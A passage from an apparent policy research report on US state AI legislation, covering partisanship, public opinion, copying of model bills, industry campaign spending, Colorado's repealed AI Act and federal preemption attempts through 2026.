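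The count also treats all laws alike, although many place no duties on companies. Winters and Weiland cite a narrower tracker from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which includes only bills that apply broadly to private organisations. It listed 56 bills, six of which had passed. Similar numbers of laws may therefore hide large differences in strictness.

The Davis team found that Democratic states focused on funding and economic development, and Republican and divided states focused on product safety. That is nearly the reverse of what the party split in legislators' votes would suggest. Both results may be right, since one describes the subjects of a state's bills and the other describes who votes for them, but the teams also sorted bills by different rules.

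### How AI became a partisan subject

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) asked why party mattered on some early AI laws but not on others. They invited 7,355 state legislators to take an online survey in late 2021, and 129 from 44 states replied. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all legislators. No one replied from California, New Jersey or Texas, where legislators file many AI bills.

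Nearly all the legislators (96%) supported careful management of AI, compared with 82% of the public who agreed with a similar statement in 2018. About two-thirds (65%) wanted to start regulating at once, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed on method, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight. The parties also disagreed on some uses of AI. For example, 51% of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

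The survey's response rate was 2%, so the legislators who replied may have been unusually interested in AI. But their answers follow the same pattern as the public's. People in both parties agree on the general need for rules and differ more on questions about government power or the police.

Jacobson and colleagues then followed four of the five laws regulating AI that they found in the states between 2019 and 2022.

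| Law | What it required | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information about software that judges the risk of releasing defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021 | Notice and consent when employers use AI to assess video interviews, and later reports on applicants' race | Both parties in favour in 2019, some Republicans against in 2021 |
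| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their algorithms for discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Limits on facial recognition in policing and schools | Democrats and some Republicans in favour |

The Idaho bill first required proof that the software was free of racial bias, and opponents disputed that such bias existed. The Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and argued for transparency instead, and the bill passed without opposition. In Illinois, Republicans accepted a duty to notify applicants, but some objected to a duty to report applicants' race. The researchers conclude that Republicans and Democrats could agree when AI seemed to raise new problems, such as software whose workings nobody could inspect, but that agreement broke down when a bill touched an old dispute such as racial discrimination.

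Interest groups influenced the outcome too. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped to draft the Idaho bill. Its members earn money when defendants have to post bail, and risk-assessment software threatened that business. Idaho's law therefore fits the interest-group explanation better than the idea that companies always resist regulation. In Colorado, 12 insurance and business organisations and two insurance agents testified against the 2021 bill or asked for major changes. Only two witnesses opposed the 2022 bill, and six academics supported it.

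Advocates could also choose how to present a bill, because AI did not yet belong to any one policy area. Jacobson and colleagues call this *subsystem shopping*. The 2022 Colorado bill, for instance, covered schools as well as police, which may have kept the debate from becoming another argument about crime.

The study did not measure voters' opinions in these states, and it covers only bills that passed, so it would miss a bill that split the parties so badly that it died in committee. Even so, the four cases suggest that a bill's wording and the groups behind it can change the vote in the same state within a year or two, without a large change in public opinion.

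Researchers surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, before and after ChatGPT's release. Democrats supported AI regulation more strongly in both surveys, but Republicans moved toward majority support between them. These officials do not vote on state laws, but their answers suggest that agreement on the need for some AI rules can grow even as party conflict over particular bills increases.

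### Comparing state opinion with state activity

CHIP50, a 2025 survey of all fifty states, is the only available source for a direct comparison. Northeastern University named the four states at the ends of the survey's scale on regulation. The table compares each one with what the Brookings pattern would predict from its electorate, income and age.

| State | Opinion in CHIP50 | AI bills predicted by the Brookings pattern |
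|---|---|---|
| Washington | Among the most worried about too little regulation | Many |
| Missouri | Among the most worried about too little regulation | Few |
| New York | Among the most worried about government overreach | Many |
| Tennessee | Among the most worried about government overreach | Few |

In these four states, the expected number of bills varies with party but not with opinion. New York is the clearest mismatch, since it has filed more AI bills than any other state. Even there, as in every state, more people worried about too little regulation than about too much.

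New York's result also depends on whether one counts bills or laws, because its legislature files many AI bills but approves few. Counting bills makes the legislature look far more active than its comparatively cautious public wanted, while counting laws makes it look cautious. A researcher would need to choose the measure before looking at the results.

Comparing all fifty states would still be a weak test because each state's opinion figure contains so much sampling error. Under the earlier assumptions, real differences between states have a variance of 9, and weighted sampling error adds about 10. The measured correlation between opinion and laws would then be √(9/19), or 0.69, of its true size. A true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.28, roughly the smallest value that would be statistically significant with fifty states, so the comparison would have only about an even chance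 of detecting it.

Even a clear correlation would leave the cause uncertain. Party might affect both opinion and law, and a state's debate over AI bills might change what its residents think. New Yorkers could be more worried about overreach because their legislators propose so many rules, as the thermostatic model would predict. CHIP50 asked its question only once, so its data cannot show whether opinion changed before the law did.

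### A direct test of opinion

A better study would ask about specific rules, such as labels on deepfakes or audits of hiring software, in every state and before legislatures acted. It would then record, for each rule and state, the year in which the rule became law. Researchers could estimate opinion with MRP from a survey as large as CHIP50, repeated each year, and leave out the years when a legislature did not meet. An event history model for this would be:

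log(h / (1 − h)) = αₛ + δₜ + βO + λL

Here h is the chance that state s enacts rule r in year t, O is support for that rule in the state the year before, and L is the strength of organised opposition to it. The constant αₛ accounts for anything about a state that stays the same from rule to rule, such as its wealth or its habit of filing many bills, and δₜ accounts for national events. If β is positive, states tend to enact the rules their residents like most.

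This design uses differences in support between rules, which are often larger than differences between states. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, national support for labels on deepfakes was 12 points higher than for audits of AI already in use, while support for labels varied by only nine points across the states and districts polled. But popular rules may also be the ones companies have least reason to fight, so without a good measure of L, the study could mistake the effect of weak lobbying for the effect of public opinion. Adding a separate constant for each rule would reduce this problem, but it would leave only the small differences in how states rank the same rules, which sampling error could hide.

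The small number of laws on some topics would also limit the study. States have passed deepfake rules often enough to support a statistical model with several state characteristics. They have passed too few laws on the most advanced AI models for that, and public opinion is least settled on those laws.

An experiment could test more directly whether public opinion influences legislators' votes. Parinandi told Grossmann that legislators find it difficult to know what the public wants on AI. Researchers could estimate support for a pending bill in every legislative district and send the figures to half the legislators, chosen at random. If those legislators voted more closely with their districts than the rest did, learning about opinion would have influenced their votes. The researchers would also have to track sponsorship and committee decisions, because most AI bills never reach a final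 vote.

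## Copying between states and bills written by outside groups

Legislators who find it hard to tell what their voters want on AI can look at laws passed in other states or start from *model bills*, templates that outside groups write for legislators to introduce. Parinandi and colleagues found no sign that an AI law in one state made its neighbours more likely to act, but ideas can also come from distant states and outside groups. The wording of bills is the most direct record of this influence.

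### Four ways a policy spreads

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Charles Shipan and Craig Volden's study of antismoking policies, distinguishes four ways that policies spread between governments. In *learning*, officials adopt a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere. In *imitation*, they copy another government to look like it, whether or not its policy worked. *Competition* is a response to the economic effects of other governments' choices. A state may avoid a rule that would drive businesses to other states, or adopt its neighbours' rule because companies prefer uniform ones. *Coercion* is pressure from a higher level of government, as when states raised their drinking ages to avoid losing federal highway money.

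It can be hard to tell why one government adopted another's policy. When a city bans smoking in restaurants, officials next door can watch how the ban works, but they may also expect to gain or lose diners. If a legislator files a bill containing a dozen sentences from a California law, the text must have come from California somehow, perhaps through a lobbyist or a third state. But the sentences would be the same whether the legislator admired the law's results, wanted to keep up with California or wanted to spare companies a second set of rules.

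Legislators who copied Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination in 2025 couldn't have learned from its results, because its requirements had not yet taken effect. They could learn only that such a bill could pass and how much opposition it would face.

Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion, a process, from convergence, the degree to which states' policies become more alike. Diffusion can happen without convergence, because legislators may reject a rule after learning from another state's trouble with it.

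### How the ACLU and Brown University compared bills

The most detailed search for model bills in AI legislation is *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University. The researchers used a keyword list to find AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, leaving out budget bills and Puerto Rico's bills, which are mostly in Spanish. They found 1,804 bills, 1,564 from the states and Washington, D.C., and 240 from Congress. In the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words, they kept only the opening and the passages around the keywords, on average 23% of the text.

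They compared these bills with three templates. Workday, a large human resources software company, reportedly wrote the first, which covers automated decision tools. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released the second, the Online Civil Rights Act, in December 2023. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative association of state legislators and businesses, finalised the third in August 2024.

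The researchers used software to split every text into sentences and discarded those with fewer than ten words. They then scored how closely each template sentence matched the text of each bill, using a method called fuzzy matching. In its basic form, the score is:

similarity = 100 × (1 − d / (a + b))

Here a and b are the lengths of the two passages in characters, and d is the number of single-character insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. The researchers used a "partial" version, which compares the shorter passage with the most similar stretch of the longer one. They called a bill highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80% or more.

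The score measures similarity in wording, which can differ a great deal from similarity in legal effect. Workday's template covers a tool only if its maker designed or marketed it to be "the controlling factor" in an important decision. If a legislator changed those words to "a substantial factor", the test in Colorado's act, the clause would cover many more tools but still score above 90%. A sentence that imposed Workday's exact rule in different words could score well below 80%.

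To check their method, the researchers compared the Lawyers' Committee template with the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which the committee had endorsed. The sentences matched almost one for one, except that the federal bill lacked the template's section on data security. The method therefore detects extensive copying.

### The 25 matches

| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Of which in Congress |
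|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **All three** | **7** | **10** | **8** | **25** | **5** |

These 25 matches may not be 25 different bills, because one bill could match both the Workday and the Lawyers' Committee templates. Only Illinois, New York and Washington have matches to both. Based on the counts for each state, at most four bills could appear twice, so there are between 21 and 25 different bills. The number of separate proposals may be smaller, because some may be companion or refiled bills. Illinois and California, for example, account for five of the nine Workday matches.

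The 20 state matches are 1.3% of the state bills. A fairer comparison leaves out bills on unrelated subjects such as deepfakes. The researchers grouped 319 state and federal bills under consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems. If all 21 matches to the Workday and Lawyers' Committee templates belong there, they make up 6.6% of that group. Even in the area where these templates were most useful, at least nine in ten bills did not reuse much of their text.

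Some of the matches may not be copies of the template. Four bills from 2023 match the Lawyers' Committee text, which came out only in December of that year. The researchers used the latest version of each bill, so legislators could have added the language later. But the committee may have drawn on the bills, or both may have drawn on an older source. Pham and colleagues raise the same doubt about the three 2023 matches with Workday's draft. They don't know when Workday began sharing it or whether the draft was based on existing bills.

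Matches to Workday's template fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025, after critical press coverage. In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* published the template and reported that bills in six states closely resembled it. Critics in the article objected that an employer could escape the rules by denying that its software was the controlling factor in a decision. Workday answered that the law should distinguish tools that are the controlling factor from those that merely inform a person who makes the final decision.

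Pham and colleagues suggest that the coverage and the opposition partly explain the fall, but the numbers are too small to show this. Even if legislators had the same opportunity to file bills in both periods, a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Colorado also passed its act between the two sessions, which gave sponsors in 2025 an enacted law to copy and may have made Workday's draft less attractive.

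The Record also describes how the text could spread between states without a company lobbyist. Workday said it hadn't lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, yet those states account for four of its nine matches. A Workday executive had presented the company's ideas to a large working group of legislators from many states, convened by Connecticut state senator James Maroney. Washington state representative Clyde Shavers, who worked on a bill with Workday and other technology companies, had also talked to a California legislator with a similar bill. Shavers wanted legislatures to avoid conflicting rules that companies would struggle to follow, a motive that fits competition better than learning or imitation.

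### Copying that the method misses

Connecticut's bill isn't among the 25 because it has fewer than ten matching sentences, although The Record reported that key language in it matched Workday's template nearly word for word. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes its findings as The Record's six bills plus one from Oklahoma. A legislator can copy the one clause that decides whom a law covers and stay far below the ten-sentence threshold. The threshold is also easier to reach with a longer template, which may have helped the Lawyers' Committee's text get the highest total.

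The comparison did not cover some other templates. The Communications Workers of America, a union, has published model legislation on AI at work, in which it lists the "Workday Bills" as bad legislation to watch for (CWA 2026). ALEC now offers a toolkit of AI bills. *AI Policy Contagion*, a commentary from the free-market think tank R Street, recommends the toolkit. It reports that Montana has passed a "Right to Compute" law, which limits state restrictions on computing, and that four other states were considering one. It uses "contagion" for the spread of rules it opposes, such as Colorado's, which it says legislators have promoted in several states, including Texas and South Carolina.

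Enacted laws may be a more important source for state AI bills than templates, because an enacted law has already survived a legislature's objections. Many state bills on hiring software follow a New York City law that requires disclosure and bias audits, according to MultiState's *Employment & AI*. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan identify a Massachusetts bill that reproduces the text of California's frontier-model law.

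A broader comparison suggests that copying between states is still uncommon. Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, compares the full texts of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. This method would detect copying from any bill in the set, whoever wrote the original. Similar texts often came from the same state, where sponsors had refiled a bill in a later session or filed duplicates in the same one. Reuse across both states and sessions was limited. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference summary that probably describes the same research, reports that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions. Even short definitions can matter, because they determine which systems and companies a law covers.

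Kim's collection is about a third the size of the ACLU and Brown sample, so it may lack some originals or copies. But the two studies found little long-range copying despite using different methods. A few groups sending the same text to every state therefore can't explain most of the growth in AI bills, though looser borrowing of ideas could still be common.

### Where copying is more common

Other subjects show that heavy copying is possible. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, studied nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They compared each state's law with those of earlier adopters using *cosine similarity*:

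similarity = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in text A and text B. A score of 1 means the two texts use the same words in the same proportions. The measure ignores word order, so "a company must notify a customer" and "a customer must notify a company" have a score of 1.

Less professional legislatures copied more. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, the model predicts that a law from New Hampshire, which has the least professional legislature, would score about 21 points closer to an earlier state's law than one from California, which has the most professional. With another index of professionalism, the gap was 14 points. Low spending on staff seemed the most likely reason, but that result did not hold in a more robust version of the model. Copying without enough staff can lead to mistakes. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill because it cited the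 wrong federal statute, an error copied from an ALEC template.

The AI matches don't follow this pattern. New York, Massachusetts and California filed 26% of the state bills in the ACLU and Brown sample but account for seven of the 20 state matches, about two more than their share would predict. However, Hansen and colleagues studied laws, while the ACLU and Brown researchers counted bills, most of which fail. A small legislature might file few AI bills and still copy much of what it passes.

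*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) compared about 500,000 state bills using an algorithm that finds the longest stretches of text two bills share in the same order, allowing for some changed or missing words. Republican legislators' bills resembled those of Republicans in other states more than Democrats' bills resembled those of other Democrats. If the same holds for AI, conservative templates could spread further than the four ALEC matches suggest, because ALEC's text was only eight months old when that sample ended.

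LaCombe, Audero and Spicka (2025), in *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies*, found that bans on gender-affirming care and on conversion therapy borrowed extensively from interest groups and other states. States were more likely to borrow from others with similar party control, ideology and legislative professionalism. The comparison with AI is imperfect because these are two well-defined policies that already had model bills, while AI legislation covers dozens of subjects. Each ban has a clear purpose and national groups campaigning on it, so legislators have less need to adapt the text.

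Copying also happens without conflict. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, examined the advice on AI that education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico had given schools. Wyoming's department used a template from the nonprofit TeachAI word for word, and West Virginia's and Utah's adapted it. The researchers looked for such overlaps by counting shared ten-word phrases and comparing sentences by meaning, which can detect paraphrases. The priorities in the guidance had no clear relationship to party control or school spending. School guidance isn't binding, and departments with few experts have little reason to rewrite a ready-made text.

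The departments also cited one another 61 times but adopted something specific from the other state in only eight cases. The other 53 citations are evidence of contact that a comparison of wording would probably miss. If legislators treat AI bills the same way, studies that compare bill text detect only a small part of the influence between states.

### Whether copying competes with public opinion

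A copied law can still follow public opinion, because voters may influence whether a legislature adopts a policy even when an outside group supplies the words. Hansen and colleagues model a legislature as first deciding whether to adopt a policy and then deciding how much text to borrow. Shipan and Volden likewise assume that officials may want re-election under all four mechanisms. A legislator who hears from parents worried about chatbots during a short session could file another state's bill in days, while drafting a new one might take too long to meet the deadline.

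A researcher could test this by comparing rules that have ready-made text with rules that don't. The figures below are invented probabilities that a state will enact a rule in a given year.

| Situation | Rule with 60% support | Rule with 80% support |
|---|---|---|
| No text to copy | 5% | 10% |
| Text available, copying replaces opinion | 15% | 15% |
| Text available, copying helps legislators answer voters | 10% | 30% |

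In both of the lower rows, laws are more common because legislators have text to copy. Popular rules lose their advantage if legislators copy bills instead of following public opinion, but that advantage grows from five percentage points to 20 if copying helps legislators respond to voters. Groups may also write templates mainly for rules they already expect to be popular, so the researcher would need to measure support before the template appeared.

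The ACLU and Brown study can't be used for this test, since it has no data on opinion and doesn't follow the matching bills to a vote. It does show where borrowed text could differ from public opinion. Most people in the Program for Public Consultation's survey supported government audits of AI already in use. According to The Record, Workday's template and the bills that resembled it relied on impact assessments, which companies could carry out themselves, instead of independent audits. If a legislature passed such a bill, a researcher who recorded only whether the state had a law on automated decisions would count it as matching the majority, even though the rule would be weaker than most voters supported.

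## Pressure from industry and from Washington

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI needs more regulation. Many AI companies oppose separate rules in each state, and the Trump administration has tried to override the states' rules. Legislators who follow voters would keep popular rules despite this pressure, while those who care more about campaign money, lobbying or federal funds would weaken or drop them. Since 2024, state legislators have kept some popular rules and weakened or dropped others.

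### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs supplied most of the AI industry's election money in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI developer Anthropic.

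AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal campaign records and found that the two super PAC networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

This money affects state AI laws indirectly, since members of Congress do not vote on them. Congress could override those laws, and state legislators who hope to move up to Congress have a reason not to anger a group with about $100 million to spend.

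New York State Assembly member Alex Bores was the clearest target. He co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's frontier-model law, and then ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for both networks, $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

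The result is poor evidence that voters punished Bores for his bill. His supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, and voters who wanted AI regulation could choose either candidate. Legislators elsewhere may still have concluded that sponsoring an AI bill can bring an $8 million campaign against them, and that they can't be sure anyone would spend $15 million to defend them.

Utah state representative Doug Fiefia abandoned a broad bill on AI and children's safety after pressure from industry and the White House, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, which summarises a Politico report from September 2026. He then defeated a sitting state senator whom Leading the Future supported, and he now plans to revive the bill.

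Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. The industry's largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, but that may only reflect the national swing that gave Democrats control of the House.

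Spending in safe seats can make a super PAC look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and a model for the AI networks. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of such groups' influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, so a record of easy wins can be useful even if the money changed no results.

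Other candidates decided that criticising the industry would win votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) lists 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which campaigns ran advertisements on "tech accountability", at an estimated cost of $60 million. By its count, Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, so it has an interest in a high count. Still, campaigns usually test messages before paying for them, so the advertisements are better evidence of salience than a poll in which respondents call AI important.

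The advertisements are weaker evidence of demand for AI rules, because only some of them warned about AI itself. The most common theme linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington.

State elections received less national attention, but their winners will vote directly on AI bills. Wolffe (2026) reports in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on California's legislative races and helped elect nine business-backed Democrats. With 100 seats on the ballot, they spent an average of at least $500,000 a seat. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) write in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that these races could decide the future of AI regulation in the state.

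Meta set aside $65 million for its political committees but took back $25 million in October, leaving $40 million, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026).

Companies, like voters, can therefore influence policy through selection, the election of different people. The nine new Democrats may share their constituents' views on most subjects but side with the industry on AI, which few voters would have noticed during the campaign. Their votes from 2027 onwards will be better evidence of the money's effect than their victories.

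### Colorado's AI Act after it passed

Colorado shows how organised groups can change a law after it is enacted. The 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI systems for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026) reports that the technology industry had already persuaded legislators to narrow the bill considerably before it passed.

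Governor Jared Polis signed the act but warned that it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to amend it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A bill to change the act failed in the 2025 regular session. Polis then put AI on the agenda for the special session that August.

Legislators in the special session had four AI bills before them, and more than 150 lobbyists worked on the bills, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 act, proposed a shorter law that would hold both developers and users of AI liable for harm. Labour unions, the ACLU and consumer groups supported his bill (Colorado Politics, 2025). Rodriguez reached a series of compromises with industry lobbyists, but the deals fell apart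 within hours, according to a newspaper column by Bzdek (2025).

Legislators then passed a bill that only moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. *Colorado Special Session Adjourns After Six Days*, from the credit union association GoWest, describes this as a last-minute compromise that all sides accepted "begrudgingly". Early drafts would have made the bill a transparency law, and some records still wrongly describe it as one.

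Business Law Today argued that the technology industry had not won, because the act was still law. But the delay gave the act's opponents five more months, and the legislature repealed it before the new start date.

| Date | Event | When duties would begin |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signs the original act | February 1, 2026 |
| August 2025 | Special session passes a delay | June 30, 2026 |
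| March 17, 2026 | Governor's workgroup proposes a replacement | No change |
| April 9, 2026 | Elon Musk's company xAI sues to block the act | No change |
| April 27, 2026 | Court pauses enforcement while the suit continues | Unclear |
| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs the replacement, SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 |

Polis convened the workgroup in October 2025. Its members came from consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capital, and all of them supported the draft. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that legislators introduced the bill on May 1 and that Polis signed it 13 days later. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6.

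The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. Companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. People can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing a case, rather than the 90 days the workgroup had proposed.

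National polls suggest that the repealed duties were closer to what most people want. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2026 survey, 74% supported government audits of AI systems already in use. Colorado's original act instead had companies assess their own systems, and the new law does not require even that. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the new law had removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But a right to know about an automated decision and to ask for a human reviewer might be just as popular.

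Lobbying was not the only reason for the change. Rodriguez himself called the original act "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), and consumer groups helped write its replacement. Those groups may still have preferred the original, since they were negotiating with a governor who disliked it, after industry opposition had already delayed it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that in 2025 several groups told legislators that technology and venture capital interests had "moved the goalposts" during negotiations.

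The timing of events helps separate industry pressure from federal pressure. The workgroup started before President Trump's executive order against state AI laws and published its draft before xAI sued. The final law follows the draft closely, so the lawsuit cannot explain most of the changes. The lawsuit may have made legislators more willing to pass them, and the executive order may have affected the workgroup's later discussions. But the industry and the governor had been asking for a narrower law since 2024.

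By December 2026, no company had ever had to comply with the original act. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) took public comments on its draft rules until October 26.

In 2026 the same legislature also passed a Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on the same day, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Colorado legislators scaled back rules that covered businesses in many industries while adding duties for a narrower group of companies.

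### Federal attempts to override state laws

*Preemption* is federal law or action that overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, and a federal agency can do so if Congress has given it the power. A president cannot preempt state laws by executive order alone, though an order can direct federal lawyers to sue states or direct agencies to withhold some grants.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, which governors, state attorneys general and state legislators had all opposed. Opposition in the Senate was weaker than the vote suggests, because the vote came after a compromise had collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate there, voted to remove it. Later in the year, supporters of preemption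 failed to add it to a defence bill.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to money from BEAD, a federal broadband programme, except for the part that pays for building networks. The order also gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to list the laws it considered onerous, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

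The administration's main court action so far has been in Colorado. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). The department argued in its complaint that the state's AI act "obligates AI developers and deployers to discriminate" and would burden small businesses and start-ups most (KUNC, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the department's request as the administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI.

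Colorado's attorney general joined the two plaintiffs, xAI and the Justice Department, in asking for a pause in enforcement, since legislators might replace the act. The judge agreed to a pause that also covers any replacement passed in the same session and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The plaintiffs therefore stopped enforcement without having to prove that the act was unconstitutional.

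xAI had less success in Minnesota, where it sued in July 2026 to block a ban on "nudification" software, which generates fake naked images of people. The judge refused to suspend the law, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), mainly because the company had waited about three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The ruling is not a judgment on whether states may pass such bans.

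The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried a different argument on July 1, 2026, when it asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be invalid wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. Colorado had already repealed the law that the proposal singled out (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Neither the FTC's argument nor the Justice Department's task force had produced a court ruling by late November (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

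Proposals in Congress have become narrower. In March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would block state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new requirements for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave states free to regulate businesses that use AI and to protect children.

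On November 19 Trahan proposed changing the bill again, to what she calls "floor preemption". If a federal law gave developers 30 days to report a serious incident, a federal floor would preserve one state's 15-day deadline but override another's 60-day deadline. A federal ceiling would give developers 30 days in both states. The comparison is harder if a state sets a shorter deadline but covers fewer kinds of incident, because someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall. Congress had not passed any of these proposals by late November, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

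### Polls on blocking state laws

In May 2025, between the House and Senate votes on the ten-year ban, the polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media, which was campaigning against the ban. The table shows the poll's questions alongside those from two later polls.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Including a ten-year ban in the budget bill | 59% opposed |
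| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Congress should not block state rules because that could roll back protections for children | 70% agreed |
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | States should not have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade" | 81% agreed |
| Toscano and Stone, 2026 | States should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home | 62% agreed |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring 2026 | Which level of government should take the lead on AI | 52% federal, 15% states |

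The 59% is the most useful of the Common Sense Media results because the other two questions contained an argument against the ban. Even so, some respondents may have objected to putting the ban in a budget bill. Republicans opposed the ban by 50% to 31%, so opposition was not limited to the president's opponents. The margin of error for the full sample of about 1,000 is roughly ±3 points, too small to put the majority in doubt.

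Both sponsors opposed federal limits on state laws. A poll for an industry group might have asked instead whether companies should follow one national standard or fifty different ones. It would probably have found a majority for the national standard, since most people who chose a level of government in Annenberg's survey wanted Washington to lead. A person can consistently want strong federal rules and also want states to be able to act until Congress passes them, or to go further afterwards. Most voters in the Common Sense Media poll wanted both levels to regulate AI. Of the proposals before Congress, a federal floor comes closest to this combination.

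The Senate's vote matched majority opinion, but voters were not the only people asking senators to remove the ban. State officials wanted to keep their own powers, and Common Sense Media had organised a coalition of 77 groups against it. The ban's defeat is therefore an example of congruence but only weak evidence of responsiveness. Supporters of preemption kept trying after the vote, which suggests they did not expect many voters to punish them for it.

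### Whether the threats deterred states

If the executive order deterred legislators, they should have introduced or passed fewer AI bills in 2026 than they otherwise would have. NCSL's totals, as given by Niparko, show no obvious drop. State legislators introduced 470 bills in 2024, about 1,000 in 2025 and 1,539 in 2026.

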